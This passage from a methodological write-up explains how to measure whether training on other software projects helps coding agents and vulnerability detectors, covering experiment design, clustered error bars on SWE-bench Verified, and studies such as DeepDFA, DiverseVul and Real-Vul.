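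The context arm tests whether training is necessary by giving the model the right project files instead of training it on the project. Without this arm, the researcher would attribute a 9-point gain to project-specific training, although the company could have gained 7 of those points by supplying the files. A fuller experiment would also give the files to the trained models.

Coding agents read files themselves, so every arm has context. Comparing the arms therefore tests whether knowledge stored in the model adds anything to what the agent can look up. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) believe it does for agents trained on a single repository.

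### Equal budgets and all available data

The comparison above uses all the available data, so one training set has 500 times as many examples as another. The company can use it to decide what to do with the data it has. A fixed-budget comparison would show which source helps more per example by training on 400 functions from other projects, 400 from the company, or 200 of each. That matters when each example costs money, as agent trajectories do. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), for instance, compares sets of 500 trajectories that differ in the repositories they come from.

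The two designs can favor different sources without contradicting each other. Training on the company's 400 functions might easily work better than training on 400 from elsewhere, but worse than training on 200,000 from elsewhere.

A fixed budget also changes what the arm with both kinds of data measures, because every function from another project replaces one from the company. If a model trained on the mixed set scores lower than one trained on 400 company functions, the other projects' data may still have been useful, but less useful than the company data it replaced. Measuring a transfer gain requires adding other projects' data without removing any company data.

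Adding data usually means training for longer, which could improve the score by itself. To check this, the researcher can train the model on the smaller set for the same number of steps, repeating its examples. Repetition may make the model memorize the examples, so the results with and without the extra steps are both worth reporting.

### What to hold equal

Apart from the projects that supply the examples, the arms should be as similar as possible in the following ways:

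- **Base model.** The same data can help one model much more than another. Shen and colleagues list results for SWE-smith, a set of training tasks with planted bugs. It brought Qwen 2.5-32B to 32.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but the newer Qwen 3-32B only to 25.6%.
- **Task type.** If the company's examples are bug fixes and the others are new features, a test on bug fixes favors the company's data for a reason unrelated to the project.
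- **Difficulty.** One-line corrections teach an agent less about searching a large repository than changes to five files do.
- **Language.** A Python project may gain little from Java projects and much from other Python projects.
- **Source of the solutions.** Solutions can come from programmers or from a stronger model, and a better teacher may improve the score whatever the project.
- **Dates.** In every arm, the training data should end before the first test example.

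Agents being compared also need the same harness, the program that gives the model tools and controls what it reads. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compares two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, on 7,102 tasks with models from one family. The average success rate was 47.3% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with OpenHands, a gap that could easily hide a transfer gain of several points or be mistaken for one.

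*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports a careful comparison of this kind. Its researchers fine-tuned one base model separately on 11,000 trajectories from each of six open collections, using the same cleaning procedure and harness. They also list scores published by other teams, which range from 51.1% to 73.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but those teams used various harnesses, so their scores don't show which data is better. Even the controlled comparison can't isolate the effect of the repositories, because the collections also differ in their tasks.

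Training and testing also involve chance, so each arm needs several runs with different random seeds. With three seeds, Shen and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.6 points on Django's 231 tasks and 7.0 on Sphinx's 44.

### The gain on each project

The researcher should calculate the transfer gain separately for every test project p:

$$G_p = S_p(B \cup C_{-p}) - S_p(B).$$

Sₚ is the score on project p, and C₋ₚ is the cross-project data without p, its forks and its copies. The base set B may be empty or contain the project's own older examples.

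An average gain can hide large differences between projects. If the gain is 12 points on one project and −5 on another, the average is 3.5, which describes neither project. Negative gains are plausible because a model trained on two hundred other projects may follow their conventions where the accounting company does the opposite.

### How many other examples replace one from the project

A learning curve shows the score for increasing amounts of training data. With one curve for each source, the researcher can look up how much cross-project data gives the same score as a certain amount of project-specific data. These invented curves extend the earlier example:

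| Number of functions | From the company | From other projects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 40% |
| 200 | 46% | 41% |
| 400 | 49% | 42% |
| 1,600 | none left | 44% |
| 200,000 | none left | 46% |

To reach 44%, the model needs 100 functions from the company or 1,600 from elsewhere, so one company function is worth 16 others. At 46%, one company function is worth 1,000 others. The model cannot reach 49% with any available amount of cross-project data. The ratio therefore depends on the score, and a researcher who quotes a ratio should give the score at which it holds.

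*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) applies the same idea to pretraining. It defines the effective data transferred as the amount of extra target data that a model without pretraining would need to do equally well. Its researchers pretrained models on English text, or on text and code in other languages, and then fine-tuned them on Python. When Python data was scarce, the results followed the formula

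$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}(N)^{\beta},$$

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python data, N is the size of the model and k is a constant. For pretraining on text and other code, α was 0.096 and β was 0.38. Doubling the model's size therefore increased the effective data transferred by 30%, while doubling the Python data increased it by only 7%. As the Python data grows, the benefit of pretraining becomes small in comparison.

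These exponents describe transfer between languages and may not hold between projects. But the general pattern probably holds, since other projects' data should matter most to a team with little of its own.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a transfer gap term, which describes how efficient fine-tuning would be after unlimited pretraining. If the gap is large, collecting more target data is more worthwhile than more pretraining. In the invented table, the cross-project curve flattens near 46%, so the company would do better to comment another hundred functions itself.

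### Leave-one-project-out testing

A project used for testing can't supply cross-project training data. That is a small loss with 200 projects but a serious one with ten. Leave-one-project-out testing addresses this by training on nine projects, testing on the tenth, and repeating until each project has been used for testing once.

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Project Defect Prediction With Meta-Learning* (2018) tested 31 ways of predicting defects on 47 project versions, for a total of 1,457 combinations. For each test, the researchers removed every version of the tested project from the training data.

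Training this many combinations is affordable only with small models. With eight test projects, the three trained arms need eight runs each, which makes 24 runs, or 72 with three random seeds. If many other projects are available, all eight test projects can be kept out of the cross-project data. One cross-project model then serves for all of them, which reduces the total to 17 runs per seed. Even so, Shen and colleagues give a cost of $1,300 for specializing an agent to one repository, so eight project-specific agents would cost about $10,000 before any repeats.

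The ten leave-one-project-out scores are not independent, because their training sets overlap almost entirely. Leaving a project out of fine-tuning also does not rule out that the model was pretrained on its code.

### Why projects are the sampling unit

Most readers of such an experiment want to apply the results to a project that wasn't in it, so the amount of evidence they get depends mainly on the number of test projects. A thousand test tasks from Django would measure the gain on Django precisely but leave the gain on any other project almost unknown.

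*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a general rule for when to treat data as grouped. The decision depends on how researchers draw the sample and assign the treatment, not only on whether members of a group resemble each other. In tests of transfer, researchers usually sample whole repositories and withhold whole projects, so both the sampling and the assignment are reasons to treat the data as grouped.

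If the question is only how a model would do on more tasks from the same repositories, the task is the right unit for calculating the margin of error. Two researchers can therefore report different margins of error for the same score and both be correct, as long as they state which question they are answering.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much tasks from one project resemble each other. It is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between projects:

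$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between projects}}{\text{variance between projects} + \text{variance within projects}}.$$

The value of ρ is 0 if every project has the same success rate, and 1 if an agent solves either all or none of each project's tasks. With an average success rate of 50%, even a ρ of 0.05 means that the projects' true rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

The design effect is the factor by which this grouping raises the variance of an average score:

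$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad m = \frac{\sum_j n_j^2}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

Here n_j is the number of tasks in project j, and m is the size-weighted mean number of tasks per project. This means m is the average number of tasks in a randomly chosen task's project. The effective number of tasks is the total number of tasks divided by the design effect. It is how many independent tasks would give an equally precise average.

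### The effective size of SWE-bench Verified

Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SymPy 75 and Sphinx 44. If the other 150 tasks were spread evenly over the remaining nine repositories, each would have 16.7, and

$$m = \frac{231^2 + 75^2 + 44^2 + 9 \times 16.7^2}{500} \approx 126.8.$$

With an assumed correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 125.8 × 0.05, or 7.29. The 500 tasks are therefore equivalent to about 69 independent tasks.

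The remaining repositories actually have different numbers of tasks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) lists 34 from Matplotlib, 32 from scikit-learn, 22 each from Astropy and xarray, 19 from pytest, 10 from Pylint, 8 from Requests, 2 from seaborn and 1 from Flask. Using these counts raises m to 129.2 and lowers the effective number of tasks to 67. For a model that solves half the tasks, the 95% margin of error grows from 4.4 points to about 12.

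The next table uses the actual numbers and adds an imaginary benchmark with five tasks from each of 100 repositories.

| Assumed correlation | Effective tasks, SWE-bench Verified | Effective tasks, 100 repositories with 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 219 | 481 |
| 0.02 | 140 | 463 |
| 0.05 | 67 | 417 |
| 0.10 | 36 | 357 |
| 1 | 4 | 100 |

Django has so many tasks that the benchmark's twelve repositories are no more informative than four with equal numbers of tasks would be. Adding another 500 Django tasks would make the average a worse guide to new projects, because Django would then make up almost three quarters of the score. At a correlation of 0.05 between tasks from the same repository, the effective number of independent tasks would fall from 67 to 35.

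The formula also assumes that the repositories are a random sample, which these are not. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that all twelve are popular open-source Python projects, whereas most engineers work on closed-source code. A margin of error can't account for this, so the uncertainty about private code is larger than 12 points.

### How large the correlation might be

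The value of 0.05 is an assumption, but a published measurement is close to it. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed 166 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the repository explains 7% of the variance in task difficulty. With twelve repositories and 500 tasks, the repository would appear to explain about 2% by chance alone, so the real share is probably nearer 5%. That may be slightly high for a single run, because its successes and failures also depend on luck.

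A comparison of two training sets depends on how correlated the gains are within each project, not the scores. If both models score well on scikit-learn, that advantage cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The remaining correlation comes from the added data helping some projects more than others. It could be small if the data teaches general debugging, or large if the data happens to come from projects similar to some of the test projects, and Bulut's figure isn't enough to tell which.

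Other outcomes can depend much more on the repository. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) studied how long pull requests from coding agents take to resolve. A pull request is a proposed code change, and it is resolved when a person or an automatic rule accepts or closes it. Across 392 repositories, the intraclass correlation was 0.39 after adjusting for features of the change, the agent and the repository. Resampling whole repositories a thousand times gave a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.52. Removing a single repository lowered the estimate to 0.31, so one project can noticeably change the result even in a sample of this size.

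The 0.39 correlation is for waiting time, which depends on the maintainers and their rules for merging, rather than for task success, which SWE-bench measures by running tests automatically. Putting 0.39 into the formula would leave only ten effective tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Russo's data don't support that conclusion.

Repeated attempts at the same task are even more alike. *Continue or Restart?* reports correlations of at least 0.71 between them in all four of its settings. At 0.71, five attempts provide as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Repeats make each task's score more reliable, but they don't replace new tasks, let alone new projects.

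### Averages per task and per project

A per-task average estimates the share of all tasks that a model solves. It counts every task equally, so a project with many tasks has more influence. A per-project average scores each project separately and then counts the projects equally, which estimates the model's success rate on a typical project.

A model's score across all examples can differ a lot from its average score per project. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) has 500 tasks in which a model must prove that software is correct, and almost half come from four repositories. Under one of its settings, Gemini 3 Pro solved 40.4% of the tasks but averaged 49.3% per repository, because it did almost perfectly on several small repositories. If their small size made the difference, the lower figure would mislead a company choosing a model for a small project, but a model can also score high on a few small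 repositories by luck.

Per-project averages are sensitive to tiny projects. In SWE-bench Verified, Flask's single task would count as much as all 231 from Django and could move the average by 8 points. With a correlation of 0.05 between tasks in the same project and a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the per-project average is about 6.5 points. It falls to 4.9 without Flask and seaborn, which together have three tasks. The researcher should therefore set a minimum number of tasks per project before seeing the results, and report both the per-project and per-task averages. If the two differ, the list of gains by project will usually show why.

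### Standard errors for grouped tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for any model evaluation with related questions. For a comparison of two models, let d be the difference between their scores on a task. The standard error of the average difference is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2},$$

where n is the number of tasks, c is a project, i is a task in it, and d with a bar is the average difference. The formula adds up the deviations within each project before squaring them. If the new data helped on nearly all of Django's tasks, Django's deviations add up to a large number and the standard error rises. If they point in different directions, they mostly cancel.

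On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On two other tests it was 1.9 and 1.1 times as large. None of these tests involves software projects, but they show that the correction can be too large to leave out. Miller also advises reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions and, when comparing two models, subtracting their scores on each question instead of comparing their averages. If both models do badly on the same questions, the subtraction removes much of the noise.

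The clustered formula is unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of at least 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the formula's confidence intervals also failed on small sets of grouped questions, while a Bayesian model that included the groups did better. SWE-bench Verified has only twelve repositories, and one of them contains almost half the tasks.

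*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows how much the strength of the evidence can depend on whether tasks or repositories are counted. Lewis tested two configurations of a harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the same model and a tight limit on how much it could read. The new configuration solved 72 tasks and the old one 43. Counted by task, the evidence for a difference is very strong (p < 0.0001). Counted by repository, six improved, none got worse and five stayed the same, which gives p = 0.0625 after a correction for running several tests. On SWE-bench Pro, however, all 11 repositories improved, and p was 0.006.

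The test by repository is cautious because it ignores the size of each improvement and counts Django the same as a repository with a handful of tasks. Lewis therefore also calculated intervals by resampling whole repositories. For the gain of 17.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, the interval was 9.6 to 20.1, compared with 10.7 to 23.7 when resampling tasks. The repository interval may be narrower because the gain was similar across repositories, or because resampling only 11 repositories of uneven size tends to produce intervals that are too narrow, so it isn't good evidence of extra precision.

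### A comparison on eight projects

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a coding agent on data from 200 projects and tests it on eight projects that are not in the training data. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Project | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after | Transfer gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 80 (40%) | 104 (52%) | +12 |
| B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 25 (50%) | +6 |
| C | 40 | 20 (50%) | 18 (45%) | −5 |
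| D | 30 | 12 (40%) | 15 (50%) | +10 |
| E | 25 | 10 (40%) | 11 (44%) | +4 |
| F | 25 | 14 (56%) | 13 (52%) | −4 |
| G | 20 | 8 (40%) | 9 (45%) | +5 |
| H | 10 | 6 (60%) | 6 (60%) | 0 |

The agent solved 172 of the 400 tasks before training and 201 after, a gain of 7.25 percentage points across all tasks. The average gain of the eight projects is only 3.5 points, because project A, which has half the tasks, gained the most.

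Suppose the trained agent solved 49 tasks that the base agent had failed, and failed 20 that the base agent had solved. Treating all 400 tasks as independent gives a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval from 3.2 to 11.3. Miller's clustered formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval from 1.8 to 12.7. Both intervals are for the per-task gain, which depends heavily on project A.

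To estimate the gain on a typical new project, the researcher can resample the projects:

1. Draw eight projects at random from the table, putting each one back before the next draw. One draw might give A, A, C, D, E, F, F and H.
2. Average their gains. For this draw, the average is (12 + 12 − 5 + 10 + 4 − 4 − 4 + 0)/8, or 3.1 points.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

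The remaining averages run from about −0.5 to 7.4 points. Programs such as *evalci* (2026) automate this kind of resampling. Resampling so few projects gives intervals that are too narrow, so it helps to also calculate an interval from Student's t distribution, which allows for the small sample. The eight gains have a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and the t interval is −1.6 to 8.6 points.

The training clearly helped on project A. For a new project, the best guess is a gain of 3.5 points, but the data are also compatible with no gain or a small loss. A researcher who reported only the interval from 3.2 to 11.3 would have overstated the gain other teams could expect.

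Another useful check is to recompute the gains with one project left out at a time. Without project A, the per-task gain falls from 7.25 to 2.5 points, while the per-project gain falls only from 3.5 to 2.3. The intervals also don't include the random variation from choosing the 200 training projects, since every result comes from the same set. To include it, the researcher would have to draw several sets of training projects and fine-tune the agent on each.

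If the gains on other projects vary as much as these, the researcher needs about 40 test projects to measure the average to within 2 points. Adding tasks would help somewhat in the smallest projects, such as H, where a single task changes the gain by 10 points, but another 200 tasks from project A would barely narrow the interval.

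## Choosing training data for defect and vulnerability detectors

A defect predictor flags the parts of a program most likely to contain bugs, so that testers can check those first. Early predictors learned from measurements such as file length, the number of lines changed recently and the number of bugs already reported, rather than from the code itself. A new project has no record of past bugs to learn from, so researchers tried training predictors on records from other projects.

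### Training on one project and testing on another

In 2009, Zimmermann and four co-authors published a large early experiment, which Zimmermann summarizes in *Cross-project defect prediction*. They collected 28 datasets from 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, SQL Server and Eclipse. For each of 622 pairs of datasets, they trained a model on one and tested it on the other. A pair counted as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Only 21 pairs (3.4%) succeeded.

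Even when two products were similar, a model trained on one did not reliably find defects in the other. The model trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, with a precision of 0.76, but the model trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of the defective parts of Firefox. Zimmermann and co-authors ran 375 statistical tests to learn which similarities between projects help. Predictions between projects in the same domain, such as two browsers, had higher accuracy but no significant advantage in precision or recall. Predictions between projects in the same programming language had higher accuracy but lower recall, which can happen when a model flags fewer parts as defective.

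The 3.4% success rate makes cross-project prediction look worse than it is, because many models fail the same standard on their own project. Zimmermann lists six kinds of predictor that earlier work had tested within a project, and only two exceed 75% in both precision and recall. Each model in the experiment also learned from a single dataset, so the results don't show how well a model trained on many projects would do. The 622 pairs all come from 12 systems, so they provide much less independent evidence than 622 unrelated pairs would.

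### Filters and adjustments

Suppose files in an open-source project average 400 lines, while those of the accounting company average 200. A model that has learned to flag files of more than 600 lines will flag almost none of the company's files, even if its 300-line files are just as risky. Two kinds of correction address this, and both need measurements of the company's files but no record of its bugs.

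Turhan and colleagues proposed a filter in 2009 that keeps only the training examples most similar to the target project. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017), in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, describe how it works:

1. Take the logarithm of every measurement, so that a few huge files don't dominate the comparison.
2. For each file in the target project, find the ten training files with the most similar measurements.
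3. Train the model only on the files found this way.

If the company has 50 files, the filter keeps at most 500 training files, and fewer if some training files are close to several company files. The filter relies on the assumption that files with similar measurements have bugs for similar reasons, which may not be true.

The other kind of correction keeps all the training files but rescales their measurements. In the version of Watanabe's method that Herbold and colleagues tested, each training value m becomes

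$$\hat{m} = m \times \frac{\text{average in the target project}}{\text{average in the training project}}.$$

A training file of 600 lines then counts as 600 × 200/400, or 300 lines, and the model learns a threshold that suits the company. Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu proposed a similar adjustment that uses logarithms and medians, which are less sensitive to extreme values.

Herbold and colleagues reimplemented 24 methods from 2008 to 2015 and tested them on 85 software versions from five collections. They excluded all other versions of the tested project from the training data. Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's adjustment ranked best overall and was in the top group for every collection and measure. Turhan's filter and Watanabe's adjustment were also nearly always among the best. They published a correction the same year as the benchmark, and *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project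 Defect Prediction Models* (2019) still lists the two adjustments as the top-ranked methods.

These simple corrections therefore performed well compared with newer, more complicated ones. But even with them, a model seldom reached 0.75 in recall, precision and accuracy, and Herbold and colleagues concluded that cross-project prediction was not ready for practical use.

The benefit of adding other projects' data is less clear for a team that has some history of its own. *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (2017) found 20 publications that compared a cross-project model with one trained and tested on random parts of the same project. Only four compared a cross-project model with one trained on the project's older versions, the data a real team would have.

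### Neural detectors on new projects

Later detectors take the code itself as input. Most of this work concerns vulnerabilities, which are defects an attacker can exploit, and the usual task is to decide whether a single function contains one. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) tested such detectors on Big-Vul, a collection of 188,636 C and C++ functions, 10,900 of them marked as vulnerable.

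They ran the experiment five times. In each round, they drew projects at random until they had at least 10,000 functions, and set these aside to test the model on new projects. From the remaining projects, they took 10,000 functions for validation and 10,000 to test it on familiar projects, and trained on the other 158,000 or so. F1 was on average 0.11 higher on familiar projects than on new ones, and the largest difference was 0.32.

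Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the average gap. When Steenhoek and colleagues retrained the detectors with different random seeds on another dataset, the standard deviation of F1 was about 0.03. The choice of test projects matters more. On new projects, the scores of LineVul, one of the strongest detectors, varied widely from round to round. Part of the gap may also come from the different test functions and from validation on familiar projects.

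The same researchers trained detectors on either 76,000 functions from Chrome or the same number from about 51 other projects. Five of six detectors had a higher median score after training on Chrome alone. This may not be strong evidence against training on varied projects, because the researchers don't state that they kept Chrome out of the test sets. Chrome supplies about 40% of Big-Vul, so if its functions were in the test sets, the detectors trained on Chrome had the advantage of a familiar project.

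Steenhoek and colleagues recommend training detectors for individual projects, but few projects have enough known vulnerabilities. FFmpeg, a widely used video program, has only 115 vulnerable functions in the version of Big-Vul used in *LineVD* (Hin and Chen, 2022), and a small company might know of five in its own code.

Hin and Chen's detector looks for the vulnerable lines within a function. Its F1 was 0.360 with a random split. When they held out one of ten large projects at a time, F1 ranged from 0.250 to 0.333 and averaged 0.287, a fifth below the random split. Hin and Chen describe this drop as slight. On new projects, the detector found nearly as many of the vulnerable lines (average recall fell from 0.53 to 0.49), but more of the lines it flagged were false alarms (average precision fell from 0.27 to 0.21).

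### Why a data-flow model loses less

A detector that ignores names should lose less performance on a new project, where most of the names are different. Steenhoek, Gao and Le tested this idea in *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2024) with DeepDFA, a small neural network that imitates data-flow analysis, a standard technique for working out which assignments to a variable can still be in force at each point in a program. For example, the analysis can show that a pointer may still be empty (`NULL`) when the program uses it, in which case the program may crash.

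DeepDFA works in four steps:

1. It describes each assignment by four properties: the function called, the type of the variable, any constant and any operator. The variable's name disappears, so `owner = NULL` in accounting software looks the same as `title = NULL` in a video player if both are text pointers.
2. It keeps only the 1,000 most frequent values of each property in the training data. Types and functions that occur in a single project mostly drop out.
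3. It passes these descriptions along the paths that the program could take, and a neural network learns how to combine them.
4. It merges the results into one description of the function and classifies it as vulnerable or not.

The researchers compared DeepDFA with LineVul and UniXcoder, two language models that process code as text. The table shows F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over five random choices of new projects from Big-Vul.

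| Detector | Mixed-project split | Cross-project split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA | 70.49 | 68.58 | 1.91 |
| LineVul | 84.03 | 71.37 | 12.66 |
| DeepDFA with LineVul | 87.89 | 71.88 | 16.02 |
| UniXcoder | 86.30 | 76.72 | 9.58 |
| DeepDFA with UniXcoder | 89.85 | 78.07 | 11.77 |

DeepDFA lost the least, but UniXcoder still scored 8 points higher on new projects.

Steenhoek, Gao and Le believe that DeepDFA transfers better because it doesn't rely on names that happen to accompany vulnerabilities in the training projects. That is plausible, but DeepDFA also couldn't use those names to raise its score on familiar projects, so its score had less far to drop on new ones. The combined detectors only partly fit the explanation, because adding DeepDFA raised the two language models' scores by 3.9 and 3.6 points on familiar projects but by only 0.5 and 1.4 points on new ones. If the language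 models mainly lacked knowledge of data flow that applies everywhere, their scores should have risen at least as much on new projects.

It is also unclear how much of DeepDFA's score comes from following data flow. A version given only the variables' types scored 68.04 on the ordinary Big-Vul test, against 68.26 for the full version. DeepDFA scored almost the same with 755 training functions as with 150,908, which suggests that it learns a fairly simple pattern and then stops improving.

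The researchers also tested the models on DbgBench, a set of real bugs that professional programmers had diagnosed. DeepDFA flagged 8.7 of 17 faulty functions on average, while the language models LineVul and UniXcoder flagged none. But DeepDFA also flagged two of the five corrected functions, for an overall accuracy of 53%. Tossing a coin for each function would flag 8.5 of the faulty ones on average, so this test is better evidence that the language models failed than that DeepDFA succeeded.

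### What more projects add

*DIVERSEVUL*, by Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), came closest to measuring a transfer gain. They merged five older collections, including Big-Vul, and held out 95 random projects for testing. They trained 11 models on the remaining projects, then trained them again with DiverseVul added, a new collection that includes 295 projects missing from the older ones. The table shows F1 for five of the models. ReVeal is a graph network, and the others are language models of 60 to 220 million parameters.

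| Model | Random split, with DiverseVul | New projects, without DiverseVul | New projects, with DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | 29.8 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| CodeBERT | 37.9 | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| PolyCoder | 32.0 | 4.1 | 11.4 |
| CodeT5 Small | 45.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| NatGen | 47.2 | 9.7 | 9.3 |

The extra data improved 10 of the 11 models on new projects, and the average F1 rose from 6.1 to 8.8. With a random split, it improved only seven models and did little or nothing for the three best. This suggests that extra projects help most on code from projects the model hasn't seen. But DiverseVul also adds functions from projects already in the training data, such as Linux, so the gain may come partly from more examples rather than more projects.

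Even with the extra data, scores on new projects were very low. Part of the drop from the random test set occurred because vulnerabilities were rarer in the new projects. The published precision, recall and false-alarm rates imply that about 8% of the functions in the random test set were vulnerable, but only 3.6% of those in the new projects. When vulnerabilities are rarer, the same false-alarm rate produces a lower precision and so a lower F1. For NatGen, this would lower F1 from 47 to about 37. The rest of the drop has another cause, because NatGen's recall fell from 43% to 6%, and recall doesn't depend on how common vulnerabilities are.

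For one of three models, giving vulnerable functions more weight in training helped more than adding projects did. Chen and colleagues set the weight in proportion to how rare those functions were. On new projects, this raised CodeT5 Small's score from 9.4 to 17.2, while adding DiverseVul had raised it by only 1.4 points. CodeBERT and PolyCoder gained 2 to 3 points from the weighting, less than they had gained from DiverseVul. Drawing equally from every training project lowered the scores of all three.

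An F1 of 17 is still too low to be of much practical use. In a new project of 10,000 functions with the same share of vulnerable functions, the improved CodeT5 Small would find about 64 of the 364 vulnerable functions and raise 312 false alarms.

### Rare vulnerabilities and wrong labels

A detector can also perform poorly on a project it was trained on. In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) built the Real-Vul dataset from the ten projects with the most vulnerable functions in Big-Vul. They put the oldest 80% of the vulnerable functions, by fix date, in the training set and the rest in the test set. They then added all the other functions from each project's codebase. They call these functions uncertain because some may contain undiscovered vulnerabilities.

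The training and test data come from the same ten projects, so a change of project can't explain the very low scores. LineVul had an F1 of 90 on Big-Vul with a random split, but after training on Real-Vul it identified no vulnerable functions, even though its accuracy was 99%. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions, it found 99% of the vulnerable ones, but its precision was 11% and its F1 was 20.

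The main reason is probably that vulnerabilities are rare in a whole codebase. The Real-Vul test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 uncertain ones. A detector that finds 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 4% of the others would have a precision of 96% on a test set split equally between the two. On Real-Vul, it would find 999 vulnerable functions and raise 36,530 false alarms, for a precision below 3%. Anyone who tests a detector on a new project therefore needs to keep the share of vulnerable functions the same as in the test they are comparing against, or report recall and the false-alarm rate separately.

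Bad labels also distort the results. Most collections mark a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, and mark the unchanged functions in the same files as safe. Suppose `close_account` and `open_account` are in the same file. A March fix changes only `close_account`, and a June fix changes `open_account`. The collection then contains the same version of `open_account` twice, once as safe and once as vulnerable. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 15% of the vulnerable functions in one earlier collection also appeared as safe, and they removed such conflicts from Real-Vul.

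They did not remove functions that a fix changed for some other reason, such as to tidy the spacing. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of vulnerable functions by hand and judged 60% of the labels in DiverseVul correct, but only 25% of those in Big-Vul. Judging by the percentages for Big-Vul, that sample was probably about 32 functions, so the true share could well be 15% or 40%. Chen and colleagues also used a strict standard, counting a label as wrong if the vulnerability was spread over several functions. Even so, the low share casts doubt on every result from Big-Vul, and also on those from Real-Vul, which takes its vulnerable functions from Big-Vul.

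If most of those labels are wrong, a detector can score above 80 only by predicting the wrong labels too. For instance, it might learn which parts of Chromium tend to change in security fixes. These patterns differ between projects, so some of the gap in DeepDFA's table may come from differences in how projects record their fixes rather than in their vulnerable code.

### How a name becomes a shortcut

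In *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT to detect vulnerable functions, using code from 700 projects. They then tested it on other functions from those projects and on functions from 200 new projects. Accuracy was 81.7% on the familiar projects and 64.0% on the new ones. Half the functions in the dataset were vulnerable, so the rarity of vulnerabilities can't explain this gap. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when it moved to new projects.

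They attribute the loss to what they call project-specific bias, which can develop as follows:

1. One training project is an image viewer in which a function called `read_tile` had several security holes. Of the 20 functions that mention `read_tile`, 18 are vulnerable.
2. During training, the model can reduce its errors by treating `read_tile` as a sign of danger. This is easier than learning to check whether the code reads past the end of the image.
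3. On other functions from the image viewer, the shortcut still works, so a mixed-project test rewards it.
4. In the accounting company's code, `read_tile` doesn't exist. The model has no other good evidence to use, or it reacts to a name that means something different there.

Li and colleagues measure how tempting such a name is with a quantity called Cond-Idf:

$$\text{Cond-Idf}(w, l) = p(l \mid w)\,\log\frac{N}{n_w}.$$

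Here p(l | w) is the share of occurrences of the word w that have the label l, N is the number of projects, and n_w is the number of projects that contain the word. If only one of 700 projects uses `read_tile`, and 90% of its occurrences are labeled "vulnerable", its value for that label is 0.9 × log 700, or 5.9. The standard function `malloc`, which reserves memory, might occur in 600 projects and have that label in 60% of its occurrences. Its value is 0.6 × log(700/600), or 0.09, although `malloc` is much more useful for finding memory errors in a new project.

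The researchers used integrated gradients to see which words influenced the model's predictions. This method gradually changes the input from a blank to the real code and adds up each token's effect on the prediction. Names invented by programmers made up 52% of the vocabulary but 87% of the most influential 1% of tokens. In 48% of the functions, the three most influential tokens were all invented names. In one example, most of the influence came from such names, and almost none came from a `malloc` call whose memory the program never released.

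### A remedy and its effect

To discourage these shortcuts, Li and colleagues group training functions that have similar execution paths. They then add a penalty that pushes the model to represent two functions similarly if they have the same label and a similar structure, whatever their names. They call this batch partition regularization. It worked best when combined with adversarial training, which also trains the model on copies of functions altered to fool it, for example by renaming a variable.

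| Training method | Familiar projects | New projects | New projects, altered to fool the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.66% | 64.01% | 61.50% |
| Adversarial training | 82.12% | 64.53% | 63.31% |
| Adversarial training and regularization | 82.76% | 64.72% | 64.83% |

Li and colleagues conclude that their method improves performance on new projects, but the full method raised accuracy there by only 0.7 points, of which the regularization contributed 0.2. Accuracy on familiar projects rose slightly more. The clearest gain, 3.3 points, was on the altered functions. On a second task, predicting variable types, adversarial training alone raised accuracy on new projects from 51.2% to 54.0%, and adding the regularization lowered it to 53.5%.

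A model can make fewer mistakes when variables are renamed and still do badly on a new project. Names may be only part of the problem, since new projects also have different libraries, structures and kinds of vulnerability. The penalty may also have removed some shortcuts while the model learned others.

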